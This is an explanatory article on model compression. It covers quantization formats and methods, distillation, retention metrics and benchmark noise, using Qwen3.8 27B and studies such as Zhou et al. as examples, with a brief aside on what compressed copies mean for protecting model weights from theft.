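# How Much Capability Quantized and Distilled Copies of Large Language Models Retain

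## What are quantized and distilled copies, and how is retention measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and nearly everything it has learned is stored in a very large set of numbers. Running a model of that size takes expensive hardware, so developers and hobbyists make copies that are cheaper to run, mainly by quantization or distillation. Quantization keeps the same numbers but stores each one less precisely, in fewer bits. Distillation trains another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the first model's outputs. Both kinds of copy usually lose some ability. How much depends on the method, the task and, more than it should, how the evaluator measures the loss.

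### Weights, tokens and precision

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies its inputs by. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) starts with a single multiplication, in which an input of 2.0 times a weight of 0.5 gives an output of 1.0. Real models do billions of these multiplications, arranged in layers. Each layer adds up products from the layer before it and passes the sums to the next. Qwen3.8 27B, the running example, has 27 billion weights in 64 layers. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, developed it, and anyone can download its weights, which makes it an open-weight model.

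Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software picks one (usually with some randomness), and the cycle repeats. Many current models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, which is step-by-step text that can run to thousands of tokens.

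Precision is how finely a computer stores each weight. The usual reference format is BF16, which uses 16 bits per weight: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (how large or small the number is) and seven for the digits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values. Mistral's *Concept Deep Dive* gives 256 values for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of values, so 2 bits can represent four values and 1 bit can represent two.

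For example, if a group of weights all lie between −0.08 and 0.07, sixteen levels spaced 0.01 apart cover the range. Quantization rounds a weight of 0.0213 to 0.02, an error of 0.0013. The file stores the rounded weight as the integer 2 and stores the scale, 0.01 per unit, once for the whole group. Every weight in the model picks up some rounding error, and the hope is that these errors mostly cancel out when the layers add up their products.

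### Two kinds of copy

The original is the starting model, at the precision its developer evaluated. A quantized copy is the same model with its weights, and sometimes its intermediate values, represented in fewer bits. It has the same layers and connections, and each weight approximates the corresponding weight in the original. Making a quantized copy requires the original's weights but often little else, because the common methods need little or no further training. The more sophisticated methods involve some work to choose which errors to tolerate.

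A distilled copy is a different network, called the student, trained on the outputs of the original model, called the teacher. The student may have a tenth of the teacher's weights or a different number of layers, and none of its weights need correspond to any of the teacher's. Depending on the training method, it learns from the teacher's answers, reasoning traces or token probabilities. Someone can therefore make a student without having the teacher's weights, if they can collect enough of its outputs.

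Because of this difference, the two kinds of copy are likely to fail in different ways. A quantized copy starts as the whole model, and quantization then damages it. A student has to learn the teacher's abilities through training, and it can learn only what the training examples exercise and what its own size has room for. Most students are already working language models before they are trained on the teacher's outputs, so they usually have abilities of their own, which complicates the measurement described below.

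The two methods combine easily. A student with 4 billion weights takes 8 GB in BF16, and quantizing it to about 5 bits per weight cuts that to 2.5 GB.

### What the files weigh

File size is the number of weights times the bytes for each weight. A byte is 8 bits, so Qwen3.8 27B at 16 bits should take 27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 GB. Migdał (2026) tested copies of this model at several sizes in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* and reports that the actual 16-bit (BF16) file is 55 GB. The small difference suggests that "27 billion" is rounded.

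Dividing a file's size in bits by the model's number of weights gives the average number of bits the file actually uses per weight. For the 4-bit file, that is 17 GB × 8 / 27 billion, or about 5 bits.

| File | Nominal bit-width | Size | Actual bits per weight | Share of BF16 size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 16 | 55 GB | 16.3 | 100% |
| Q8_0 | 8 | 29 GB | 8.6 | 53% |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 17 GB | 5.0 | 31% |
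| UD-Q2_K_XL | 2 | 10.7 GB | 3.2 | 19% |
| UD-IQ1_S | 1 | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | 11% |

The nominal bit-width is therefore a label more than a measurement. The "2-bit" file spends over 3 bits per weight, and the "1-bit" file spends nearly 2. This is normal for the format. For a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation lists 4.89 bits per weight for the same 4-bit type, 3.16 for a standard 2-bit type and 2.00 for the smallest 1-bit type. (llama.cpp is a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers.)

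The extra bits come partly from storing scaling information alongside the weights. In a common 2-bit format, every 16 weights share a 4-bit scale and a 4-bit offset, which adds half a bit per weight, and another pair of numbers for every 256 weights brings the total to 2.625. The rest come from deliberately storing some weights at higher precision. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide explains that one file can mix several precisions, and that a good mixture cuts the error a lot for a slight increase in bits per weight. The table that converts tokens into numbers is a typical candidate for higher precision. In Qwen3.8 27B it has 248,320 rows of 5,120 weights, or 1.27 billion weights, a little under 5% of the model. Keeping it at 8 bits in a file that otherwise uses 2 would raise the average by about 0.3 bits.

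So two studies of "2-bit" models may be testing quite different things. The files under the same label can also change over time. Unsloth, the company that made these files, replaced most of the versions that Migdał tested within days of the model's release, and by late 2026 it was announcing another generation on its *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* page.

The 4-bit file lets the model run on a gaming card instead of data-center hardware. Running a model takes memory for the weights plus working memory that grows with the length of the text, which Migdał put at about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens for this model. A 24 GB card can hold the 17 GB file and the working memory for about 64,000 tokens, but less than half of the BF16 original.

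Both the size of a copy and the capability it retains matter to someone protecting a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), described weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI company because a thief who has them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. It urged companies to centralize all copies on a few monitored systems, and it listed less secure extra copies and distillation among 38 routes of attack. It also assumed that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes illicit copying easier to notice or prevent. Quantization weakens that assumption. A model with a trillion weights takes 2 terabytes at 16 bits but about 0.6 at 5 bits, so it can be copied over a slow connection in under a third of the time. With distillation, the teacher's file never has to move. A follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore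 and colleagues, 2026), still describes weights as something a company can centralize on secured servers. That works only if the company also guards quantized and distilled copies, and whether those need the same protection depends on how much capability they retain. Most measurements of retention come from open-weight models, so any conclusion about closed frontier models is an inference from those.

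### Retention, with and without guessing

In its simplest form, retention is the copy's score divided by the original's. If the original scores 85% on a test and the copy scores 82%, retention is 82/85, or 96.5%.

On a test with four choices per question, however, blind guessing earns 25%, and a copy that had lost everything would still collect those points. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, therefore subtract the guessing score from both sides:

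retention = (copy − chance) / (original − chance)

With the same scores, this gives (82 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 57/60 = 95%. Zhou and colleagues set chance at 25% for four-choice questions, 50% for two-choice questions, and roughly zero where the model has to produce the answer.

Correcting for chance barely changes the retention figure for a good copy, but it changes the figure a lot for a badly damaged one. Migdał found that the 1-bit file of Qwen3.8 27B scores at about the level of chance, 25%, on GPQA Diamond, a four-choice science test on which Qwen reports 89.2% for the original. Without the correction, retention is 25/89.2, or 28%, which suggests a weak but usable model. With the correction, retention is about zero, which is more accurate because the copy does no better than random guessing.

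Corrected retention is unstable when the original is weak. Suppose the original scores 35% on a four-choice test and the copy scores 32%. Uncorrected retention is 91% and corrected retention is 70%, but a few lucky guesses could change the corrected figure a lot because its denominator is only 10 points, the original's margin above chance. Corrected retention can also fall below zero, for instance when a damaged copy generates text until it reaches its length limit without giving an answer. It can exceed 100% too. Zhou and colleagues report 8-bit copies of five Qwen3 models at between 100.1% and 100.8% of their originals, and the excess is almost certainly noise.

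Neither version shows how many new mistakes the copy makes. A drop in accuracy from 85% to 82% raises errors from 15 to 18 per hundred questions, an increase of a fifth. That may not matter to someone who needs a single answer, but in a long task where one bad step spoils the result, the extra errors could matter more than "95% retention" suggests.

A copy's overall score also depends on how the test results are averaged. Zhou and colleagues use five tests of commonsense, two of knowledge and four of reasoning. They average within each type first and then across the three types, so each knowledge test counts for a sixth of the total and each commonsense test for a fifteenth. A plain average over all eleven tests would also be defensible, but it would give the commonsense tests almost half the weight.

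Other measures take less compute and compare the two models' predictions without running any tasks. One is token agreement, which is how often the copy and the original rank the same next token first. It counts every changed token equally, though the change may be anything from a harmless paraphrase to an error that makes the answer wrong.

### Gap closed

Retention works less well for students, because a student was usually worth something before the teacher came along. Suppose a student scores 30 before distillation and 60 after it, and the teacher scores 80. The student now has 60/80 = 75% of the teacher's score. But it already had 37.5% at the start, and the teacher deserves no credit for that part. The gap closed counts only the movement:

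gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Here that is (60 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 60%.

The two figures can differ widely. A student that begins at 55 and ends at 60 under the same teacher also finishes with 75% of the teacher's score, but it has closed only 5 of 25 points, or 20% of the gap. Reporting only the 75% makes the two cases look identical. Gap closed needs no correction for guessing, because subtracting 25 from all three scores leaves the differences between them unchanged. However, when the student starts close to the teacher, the denominator is small and the figure is unstable.

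Retention is more useful to a security team assessing a leaked copy, because it compares what someone can do with the copy to what they could do with the original. Gap closed is better for judging what the teacher's outputs added. If an attacker could have downloaded the 55-point student for free, access to the teacher added 5 points, whatever the retention figure.

### The tests

Five benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test questions or tasks, come up repeatedly in this field.

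- **AIME** (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a US high-school contest with 15 questions per paper and whole-number answers; evaluators often combine a year's two papers into a 30-question test.
- **GPQA Diamond** has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with four choices each.
- **LiveCodeBench** collects problems from programming contests and runs the model's code to see whether it works. Qwen reports 90.3% for Qwen3.8 27B on version 6.
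- **Terminal-Bench** gives a model practical jobs to carry out through a computer's command line, over many turns. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, and Qwen reports 73.0%.
- **MMLU** has about 14,000 four-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. Zhou and colleagues class it as a test of knowledge.

Chance is 25% on GPQA Diamond and MMLU, and close to zero on the others.

A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Qwen3.8 27B has a setting for how much it reasons before answering, and Migdał found that this setting changed the GPQA Diamond score drastically, while quantization down to 4 bits made little difference. Time limits and the space allowed for the answer also affect scores. If an evaluator compares a copy's score with a published score for the original obtained under different conditions, the retention figure may mostly reflect the difference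 in conditions. To avoid this, Migdał first ran the BF16 original and reproduced Qwen's published results, then tested the copies.

### Sampling noise

On a 30-question test, each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. If the original model answers 24 questions correctly and the copy answers 22 correctly, retention is 92%. One more correct answer by chance would raise it to 96%.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, the score will land within two standard errors of the value that an endless supply of similar questions would give. For a model that scores 80%, this works out as follows:

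| Test | Questions | Value of one question | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME (two papers) | 30 | 3.3 points | ±14 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 1.1 points | ±8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 points | ±6 points |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | under 0.01 points | ±0.7 points |

The tests that most resemble valuable work are also among the noisiest. If a copy lost 3 points on Terminal-Bench, a single run would not reliably detect it.

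Those margins are too wide for comparing a copy with its original, because both answer the same questions. A question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so the shared difficulty cancels and only the questions on which they disagree matter. Suppose that, of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the original gets 12 right that the copy misses, and the copy gets 8 right that the original misses. The copy is behind by 4 questions, or 2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about √20/198, or 2.3 points, so even with this method a 2-point loss can't be distinguished from chance. In a related remark, Migdał calls the 95% intervals on his charts very conservative as a guide to how much a score would vary from run to run.

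Part of that run-to-run variation comes from the randomness in picking tokens, which means the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Repeating the test and averaging the scores reduces this part, but doesn't make up for a small number of questions, since sixteen runs of AIME still use the same 30 problems. Repetition is also expensive. Migdał spent around $3,000 on rented processors for his informal comparison and never ran the 8-bit copy on Terminal-Bench, reasoning that its score had to lie between those of the 4-bit copy and the original. When Zhou and colleagues rank pairs of settings, they handle noise by discarding any pair whose retention differs by less than one percentage point.

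## How is a model stored in fewer bits without breaking it?

Storing a weight in 4 bits replaces it with one of sixteen values. A quantization method determines those values and assigns one to each weight. The simplest method does little harm at 8 bits but a lot at 3 or 2. Most of the methods below are designed to reduce that harm without retraining the model.

### Evenly spaced levels

Uniform quantization spaces the levels evenly between the smallest and the largest weight. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the step between neighboring levels as

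step = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

where b is the number of bits. (Sixteen levels have fifteen gaps between them, hence the −1.) Each weight moves to the nearest level, and the file stores the number of that level.

The weights −0.9, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, for example, span a range of 1.5. At 4 bits the step is 1.5/15 = 0.1, so the levels are −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 0.6. The file stores the weights as 0, 7, 10 and 15, and the software recovers them by computing minimum + step × number. The recovery is exact here because all four weights fall on a level. Real weights rarely do, but rounding moves a weight within the range by at most half a step, or 0.05 in this example.

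Now add a fifth weight, an outlier of 6.0. The range grows to 6.9 and the step to 0.46.

| Weight | Recovered without the outlier | Recovered with the outlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 6.0 | | 6.0 |

The outlier is stored exactly, but −0.2 changes sign and rounds to the same value as 0.1. Eleven of the sixteen levels lie between 0.6 and 6.0, where there are no weights.

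Removing bits also widens the step between representable values. Over the same range, a 2-bit step is five times as wide as a 4-bit step. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation for the average squared error, the step squared divided by 12, so going from 4 bits to 2 makes the error about 25 times as large.

### Small groups

Quantization methods usually handle outliers by splitting each row of weights into small groups and giving each group its own step. If 6.0 falls in a different group from the other four weights, those four are rounded exactly as before, and the outlier reduces precision only for the weights in its own group. Smaller groups therefore often improve quality at the same nominal bit-width.

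*OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura et al., 2026), which describes Fujitsu's compression toolkit, gives 128 consecutive weights as a common group size. The older llama.cpp formats use 32. Smaller groups push a file further above its nominal bit-width. If each group stores a 16-bit step and a 4-bit offset, they add 0.16 bits per weight for a group of 128 and 0.63 for a group of 32. The newer llama.cpp formats reduce this overhead by quantizing the steps too.

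### Rounding with the output in mind

Round-to-nearest moves each weight to its nearest level, independently of the others. It is fast, needs no data, and serves as the baseline for other methods. Ichikawa and colleagues explain that its weakness is treating all errors alike, including those that barely change what the layer computes.

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, aim at the layer's output instead. They run some sample text, called calibration data, through the model and record the inputs X that reach each layer. For a layer with weights W, they then look for quantized weights Ŵ that minimize

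‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ measures a layer's error as the squared difference between the outputs of the original layer and the quantized layer on sample text. It rounds the weights one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error.

For example, suppose two weights, 0.24 and 0.34, have inputs that are almost always equal, so only their sum, 0.58, matters. With a step of 0.1, round-to-nearest gives 0.2 and 0.3, and the sum drops to 0.5. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.2, but it adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.38 and rounds to 0.4, for a sum of 0.6. The layer's output is closer to the original than under simple rounding, even though the second weight has moved further from its original value.

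The general rule for the adjustment, after rounding weight number q from w to quant(w), is

change to the remaining weights = −(w − quant(w)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (column q of H⁻¹), with H = 2XXᵀ

The matrix H records which inputs tend to rise and fall together, so the correction goes mostly to weights whose inputs vary with the input of the weight just rounded. An earlier method chose the best weight to round next at every step, which was far too slow for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works almost as well, and used it to quantize a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on one graphics processor.

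In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that a few weights matter far more than the rest. When they rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to 3 bits, its perplexity rose from 10.9 to 23.5. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits lowered it to 11.4 when they chose the channels that multiply the largest activations (the intermediate values that pass through the model). Choosing the channels with the largest weights barely helped.

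Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit numbers in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets a similar benefit by scaling. It multiplies an important weight by a factor before rounding and divides the matching input by the same factor. With a rounding step of 0.1, a weight of 0.24 normally becomes 0.2, an error of 0.04. If the weight is first doubled to 0.48, it rounds to 0.5. Halving the input makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.25, an error of 0.01. On average, doubling a weight halves its rounding error. At a factor of 4, however, the scaled weights were often the largest in their groups, which widened the step for the other weights, and the model did worse than at a factor of 2.

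Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023) found in *SpQR* that in some cases 1% of the weights caused over 75% of the quantization error, so they keep about 1% at 16 bits and use GPTQ to compress the rest to 3 or 4. These "outliers" are weights whose rounding would disturb the layer's output a lot, and they need not be large. Keeping them at 16 bits adds roughly 0.16 bits per weight, averaged over all the weights, plus the space needed to record their positions.

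Zhou and colleagues compared these methods at 3 bits, separately measuring the size of the weight errors and how strongly they line up with the activations a task produces. Round-to-nearest did badly on both measures, and SpQR did well on both. AWQ's errors were fairly small but lined up more with the activations, whereas GPTQ's main problem was the size of its errors. The choice of method affects test scores much more at 3 bits than at 4. Some of SpQR's advantage probably comes from the extra bits it stores.

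### Calibration data

GPTQ, AWQ and SpQR all need a small amount of calibration data. For GPTQ, Frantar and colleagues used 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens from a web crawl, or about 262,000 tokens. None of the three methods trains the model on this text in the ordinary sense, unlike quantization-aware training, which continues training with the rounding simulated.

A copy may match the original model closely on text like the calibration data and less closely on other text. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ runs this risk because it fits the weights to the calibration data, while AWQ uses that data only to measure the average size of the activations. Unsloth, which made the Qwen3.8 files described earlier, says in its 2026 documentation that it refined its calibration set for agentic coding, chat and multilingual use. It also tests its copies on text outside that set and reports no overfitting,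 though these are a vendor's tests of its own product.

### Spreading the outliers out

Rotation methods shrink the outliers before rounding. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the activations by a Hadamard matrix, a table of +1s and −1s with a scaling factor. Each resulting number is a mixture of many of the original ones, so an outlier is spread across many numbers. The reverse operation is built into the neighboring weights and cancels the first, so the model's output stays the same until rounding begins.

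Mixing −0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 6.0 in this way gives 3.25, −2.85, −3.35 and 2.55. The largest magnitude falls from 6.0 to 3.35, which nearly halves the step in the many formats that set it by that magnitude. Mixing more values shrinks a lone outlier further, by a factor of √h for h values, or 64 for 4,096 values.

*DFRot* (2024) traces the idea behind QuaRot from QuIP, which used random rotations to make weights easier to round, to SpinQuant, which learns the rotation by optimization. The paper also explains rotation's advantage over rescaling, which can make activations easier to quantize only by making the weights harder to quantize.

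### Errors from one layer to the next

Most of these methods quantize one layer at a time, but a layer in a quantized model also receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it. GPTQ accounts for some of this error by calibrating each block of layers on the output of the blocks it has already quantized. Ichikawa and colleagues describe how software with more memory can adjust a whole block together, or even the whole model, to match the original's outputs.

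Even so, it is a little surprising that a model still works with a rounding error in nearly every weight across dozens of layers. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of the main layers of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to a 4-bit format with no calibration. The model lost only 0.43 percentage points on average over six benchmarks. The usual explanation, that the rounded weights stay close to the originals, seems incomplete. When they rounded an untrained model of the same design, with random weights, its weights stayed just as close, but the error in its final intermediate values was 5.5 times as large.

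The difference seems to come from what training does to the layers. In the trained model, the error a block adds tends to point against the error it inherits from earlier blocks. Over the first 48 of 64 blocks, this opposition cancelled about half of the squared error that the blocks added. When Chen and colleagues removed the opposition in blocks 17 to 48, by turning each added error perpendicular to the inherited one without changing its size, the final relative error almost tripled.

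The output layer also helps, because the remaining error changes the scores of high-ranked tokens relatively little. Even so, the copy's first-ranked token differed from the original's at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text.

The same pattern appeared in the other open-weight families they tested, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. It develops during ordinary pretraining, so closed frontier models probably have it too, but that is an inference.

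### More bits for some layers

One file can store different layers at different precisions. OneComp automatically chooses which layers get more bits by measuring how sensitive each layer is to rounding and then solving for the best allocation that fits a given amount of memory.

Unsloth's "dynamic" files apply the same idea in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads. The company chooses a quantization type for every layer, separately for each model, so the layers it compresses most in Google's Gemma 3 differ from those in Meta's Llama 4. It does not train the model further.

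A name such as Q4_K_M describes how a file stores most of its weights, but gives little information about how the file's maker chose the values. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that llama.cpp's tools now include techniques from GPTQ and AWQ. Two files with the same name, made from the same model, can differ in quality because one maker took more care over the rounding or the calibration text.

### Block formats with a shared scale

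The newest 4-bit formats follow the hardware. Recent NVIDIA chips can multiply numbers in MXFP4 and NVFP4 directly, and recent AMD accelerators support MXFP4. Both formats replace the even levels with a tiny floating-point number, which can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. The levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are. Each group of weights shares a scale, and the software recovers a weight by multiplying its 4-bit value by that scale. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, set out the differences:

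| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights per group | 32 | 16 |
| Group scale (8 bits) | a power of two | a floating-point number |
| Bits per weight | 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 | 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 |

NVFP4 also has one scale for the whole matrix, which adds almost nothing to the size.

The four weights from the first example show why the type of scale matters. *ScaleSweep* (2026) gives formulas for the usual NVFP4 recipe, in which the scale maps the largest magnitude in the group to 6, the top of the range. Here the scale is 0.9/6 = 0.15, ignoring a small rounding of the scale. The weights decode to −0.9, −0.225, 0.075 and 0.6.

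MXFP4's scale must be a power of two, and the standard rule gives 0.125. Dividing −0.9 by 0.125 gives −7.2, which is below the format's minimum of −6, so it is stored as −6. The restored weights are −0.75, −0.19, 0.125 and 0.5.

*MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi et al., 2026) proposes moving up to the next power of two whenever the largest scaled value would reach 7 or more. In this example, −0.9 would then become −1.0, a smaller error. This beat the standard rule 67% of the time across the 4-bit configurations tested on six Llama and Qwen models.

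Egiazarian and colleagues found that, with simple rounding, rotation makes MXFP4 more accurate and NVFP4 less accurate. NVFP4 groups are so small that an outlier affects few other values, and the finer scale preserves the outlier itself almost exactly. Rotation removes that advantage by spreading the error over the whole group. Frumkin and colleagues saw a similar pattern on average, although the best recipe for an individual model sometimes did not follow it.

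Egiazarian and colleagues judge that neither format is automatically better than 4-bit integers. The integers' evenly spaced levels reproduced all four example weights exactly, but only because the example was built that way. The new formats' reliable advantage is speed on the chips that support them.

### Weights, activations and the attention cache

The methods so far mostly aim to shrink the weights. Software can also quantize two kinds of numbers that exist only while the model is running.

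Quantizing activations as well as weights speeds up arithmetic, because the chip can then multiply two low-precision numbers. But activations depend on the input, so the software has to quantize them while the model runs, and they have severe outliers. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found activations up to 20 times larger than the rest. In models with about 6.7 billion weights or more, these outliers appeared in every layer, concentrated in six or seven of the thousands of dimensions. Setting those dimensions to zero made perplexity 600% to 1,000% worse. Their method therefore multiplies the outlier dimensions at 16 bits and everything else at 8.

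The attention cache, usually called the KV cache, stores lists of numbers called keys and values for every token so far, so the model does not have to recompute them at each step. It makes up most of the working memory that grows with the length of the text. If a model has 32 layers and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each, the cache holds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token. For 32,000 tokens, that takes about 4.2 GB at 16 bits per number and about 1 GB at 4 bits.

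Errors in the cache can build up over a long reasoning trace, because each new token depends on the stored values of earlier ones. *KVarN* (2026) attributes much of the damage to badly scaled tokens, and reports almost no loss at 2.3 bits per number after correcting the scaling.

Researchers abbreviate these choices. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. *QATFactory* (2026) classes MXFP4 and NVFP4 as W4A4 formats because they normally apply to both weights and activations. Frumkin and colleagues write the activations first, as in A6W4. Liu and colleagues add a third number for the cache, so their 4-16-16 is W4A16 with a 16-bit cache. A suffix such as g128 gives the group size.

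Only the W number affects the size of the file that someone would have to steal. Whoever runs the model chooses the other settings, so a thief with enough memory could run a file made for W4A4 with 16-bit activations. A W4A4 test score may therefore understate what the stolen file can do.

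## How much is lost at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits?

An 8-bit copy of a language model usually scores the same as the original, and a 4-bit copy usually loses a few percent of that score. At 3 bits the loss ranges from a few percent to more than half, depending on the model's size, the quantization method and the task. At 2 bits the common methods ruin most models, although a few newer methods preserve most of the original score.

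The most systematic evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used four methods to make 76 quantized copies of ten open-weight models from five families. They quantized only the weights, tested the copies on 11 benchmarks, and corrected every retention figure for guessing.

### One model family at four bit-widths

The team tested five sizes of Qwen3, all quantized with GPTQ, on nine of the study's 11 benchmarks to show the effects of bit-width and size together.

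| Retention (%) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 bits | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 bits | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 bits | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

At 4 bits, the smallest model lost 29% of its margin over guessing and the largest lost 2%. At 3 bits, they lost another 40 and 10 percentage points, respectively. At 2 bits, models of every size kept less than 10% of their margin, which is so close to guessing that their ranking no longer means much.

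The correction for guessing magnifies small drops in weak models, so it may explain part of the small models' loss, but small models also lose more in uncorrected scores. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B scored 73.1% at 8 bits and 72.7% at 4 bits, while the 0.5B model fell from 21.3% to 12.8%.

Losses at 8 and 4 bits were often too small to detect in other recent work too. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared originals with ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit copies, whose weights took 2.7 to 3.6 times less memory, and found small accuracy changes in both directions. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested three small Qwen 3.5 models on practical data tasks and found no detectable difference between the 4-bit copies and the originals at any size. The 9B model scored 80.0% at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16. The test had so few tasks, though,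 that a loss of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### The method matters most at 3 bits

Zhou and colleagues ran all four methods on the same six models, which have between 7 and 14 billion weights. (The GPTQ row also includes Mistral 7B.)

| Method | Retention at 4 bits | Retention at 3 bits | Median drop from 4 to 3 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round-to-nearest | 91.6–96.9% | 37.9–75.7% | 43.7 points |
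| GPTQ | 93.6–98.1% | 67.5–90.8% | 12.7 points |
| AWQ | 86.7–96.1% | 72.6–87.1% | 10.8 points |
| SpQR | 94.9–98.7% | 88.5–94.5% | 5.9 points |

At 4 bits, even simple rounding works tolerably. At 3 bits, Qwen3-8B keeps 38% of its ability with simple rounding and 91% with SpQR. AWQ lost only 2.8 points between 4 and 3 bits on Qwen2.5-7B, but that small drop makes AWQ look slightly better than it is, because its 4-bit copy had already fallen to 86.7%.

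Two teams can also get very different results from the same method. Zhou and colleagues' 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-14B retained 90.8%. *Robust Ultra Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization via Stable Diagonal Curvature Estimate* (2026) reports a 3-bit GPTQ copy of the same model that scored 40.4% on a set of standard tests, down from the original's 67.8%, and 0.97 out of 10 on a chat benchmark, down from 7.54. In the same experiment, an AWQ copy scored 63.2% on the standard tests. A fault in that GPTQ run seems more likely than a general limit at 3 bits. Perplexity, the usual quick check, did not reveal the problem, because the GPTQ copy's figure (8.33) was better than the AWQ copy's (8.90).

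### Which abilities go first

At 3 bits, models kept a larger share of their scores on commonsense tests than on tests of knowledge or reasoning in all 25 combinations of model and method that Zhou and colleagues tried. Commonsense tests ask, for example, which ending fits an everyday story. The gap is widest in small models. The 3-bit Qwen3-1.7B kept 70% of its commonsense score, 39% of its knowledge score and 24% of its reasoning score, while the 14B model kept 94%, 84% and 86%. Knowledge scores sometimes fell more than reasoning scores and sometimes less.

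The format of the tests may explain some of this. All five commonsense tests are multiple choice, so the copy only has to rank the right option first, whereas one knowledge test and one reasoning test require a written answer. Quantization seems to harm written answers more. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the small model Phi-4-mini averaged 65.9 on written math and coding problems at 4 bits, 3.5 at 3 bits and zero at 2 bits, a steeper fall than on question answering. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) broadly recommends 8-bit GPTQ for medical use, but found that 4-bit copies lost up to 23% on an open-ended health test, more than on multiple-choice exams.

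However, format can't be the whole explanation, because retention can also differ between two multiple-choice tests. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives scores for a 2-bit copy of Mixtral 8x7B. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical sense, the copy scored 76.4% against the original's 83.7%. On MMLU, it scored 42.8% against 67.9%. After correction for guessing, the copy retained 79% of the original's score on PIQA but only 42% on MMLU.

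### From rounding errors to wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues explain these differences with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is what a layer of the original computes, and the noise is the change that rounding makes to it. For one output of a layer, with weights w, rounding errors δ and inputs x, the ratio is

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ [average of (w·x)² / average of (δ·x)²]

The unit is the decibel, and 10 decibels more means a signal ten times as strong relative to the noise. The ratio splits exactly into three terms:

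SNR = M + S − N

M compares the size of the weights with the size of their rounding errors. S measures how strongly the task's inputs line up with the weights, and N measures how strongly they line up with the rounding errors.

For example, suppose an output has two weights, 0.6 and 0.8. Their inputs vary independently, and the first is typically three times as large as the second. Rounding shifts one of the weights by 0.1. If it shifts the second weight, the signal is 388 times as strong as the noise, or 26 decibels. If it shifts the first, which has the larger input, the ratio is only 43, or 16 decibels. M is 20 decibels in both cases, because the squared weights add up to 1 and the squared error is 0.01, so N accounts for the whole difference.

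Removing bits lowers M, hardly affects N and leaves S unchanged. M is the same for every task because the stored weights don't change, so the ratio varies between tasks only through S and N. Of the three kinds of text the team compared, grade-school math problems had the lowest ratio, mostly because their inputs line up more with the rounding errors. This is consistent with the heavier losses on reasoning tests. Model size changes all three terms, and larger models usually, though not always, have a better ratio.

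The second half of the account concerns what happens to an error after the layer that caused it. If R is the accumulated noise entering a layer, relative to the signal, then approximately

R after the layer = G × R before the layer + Q

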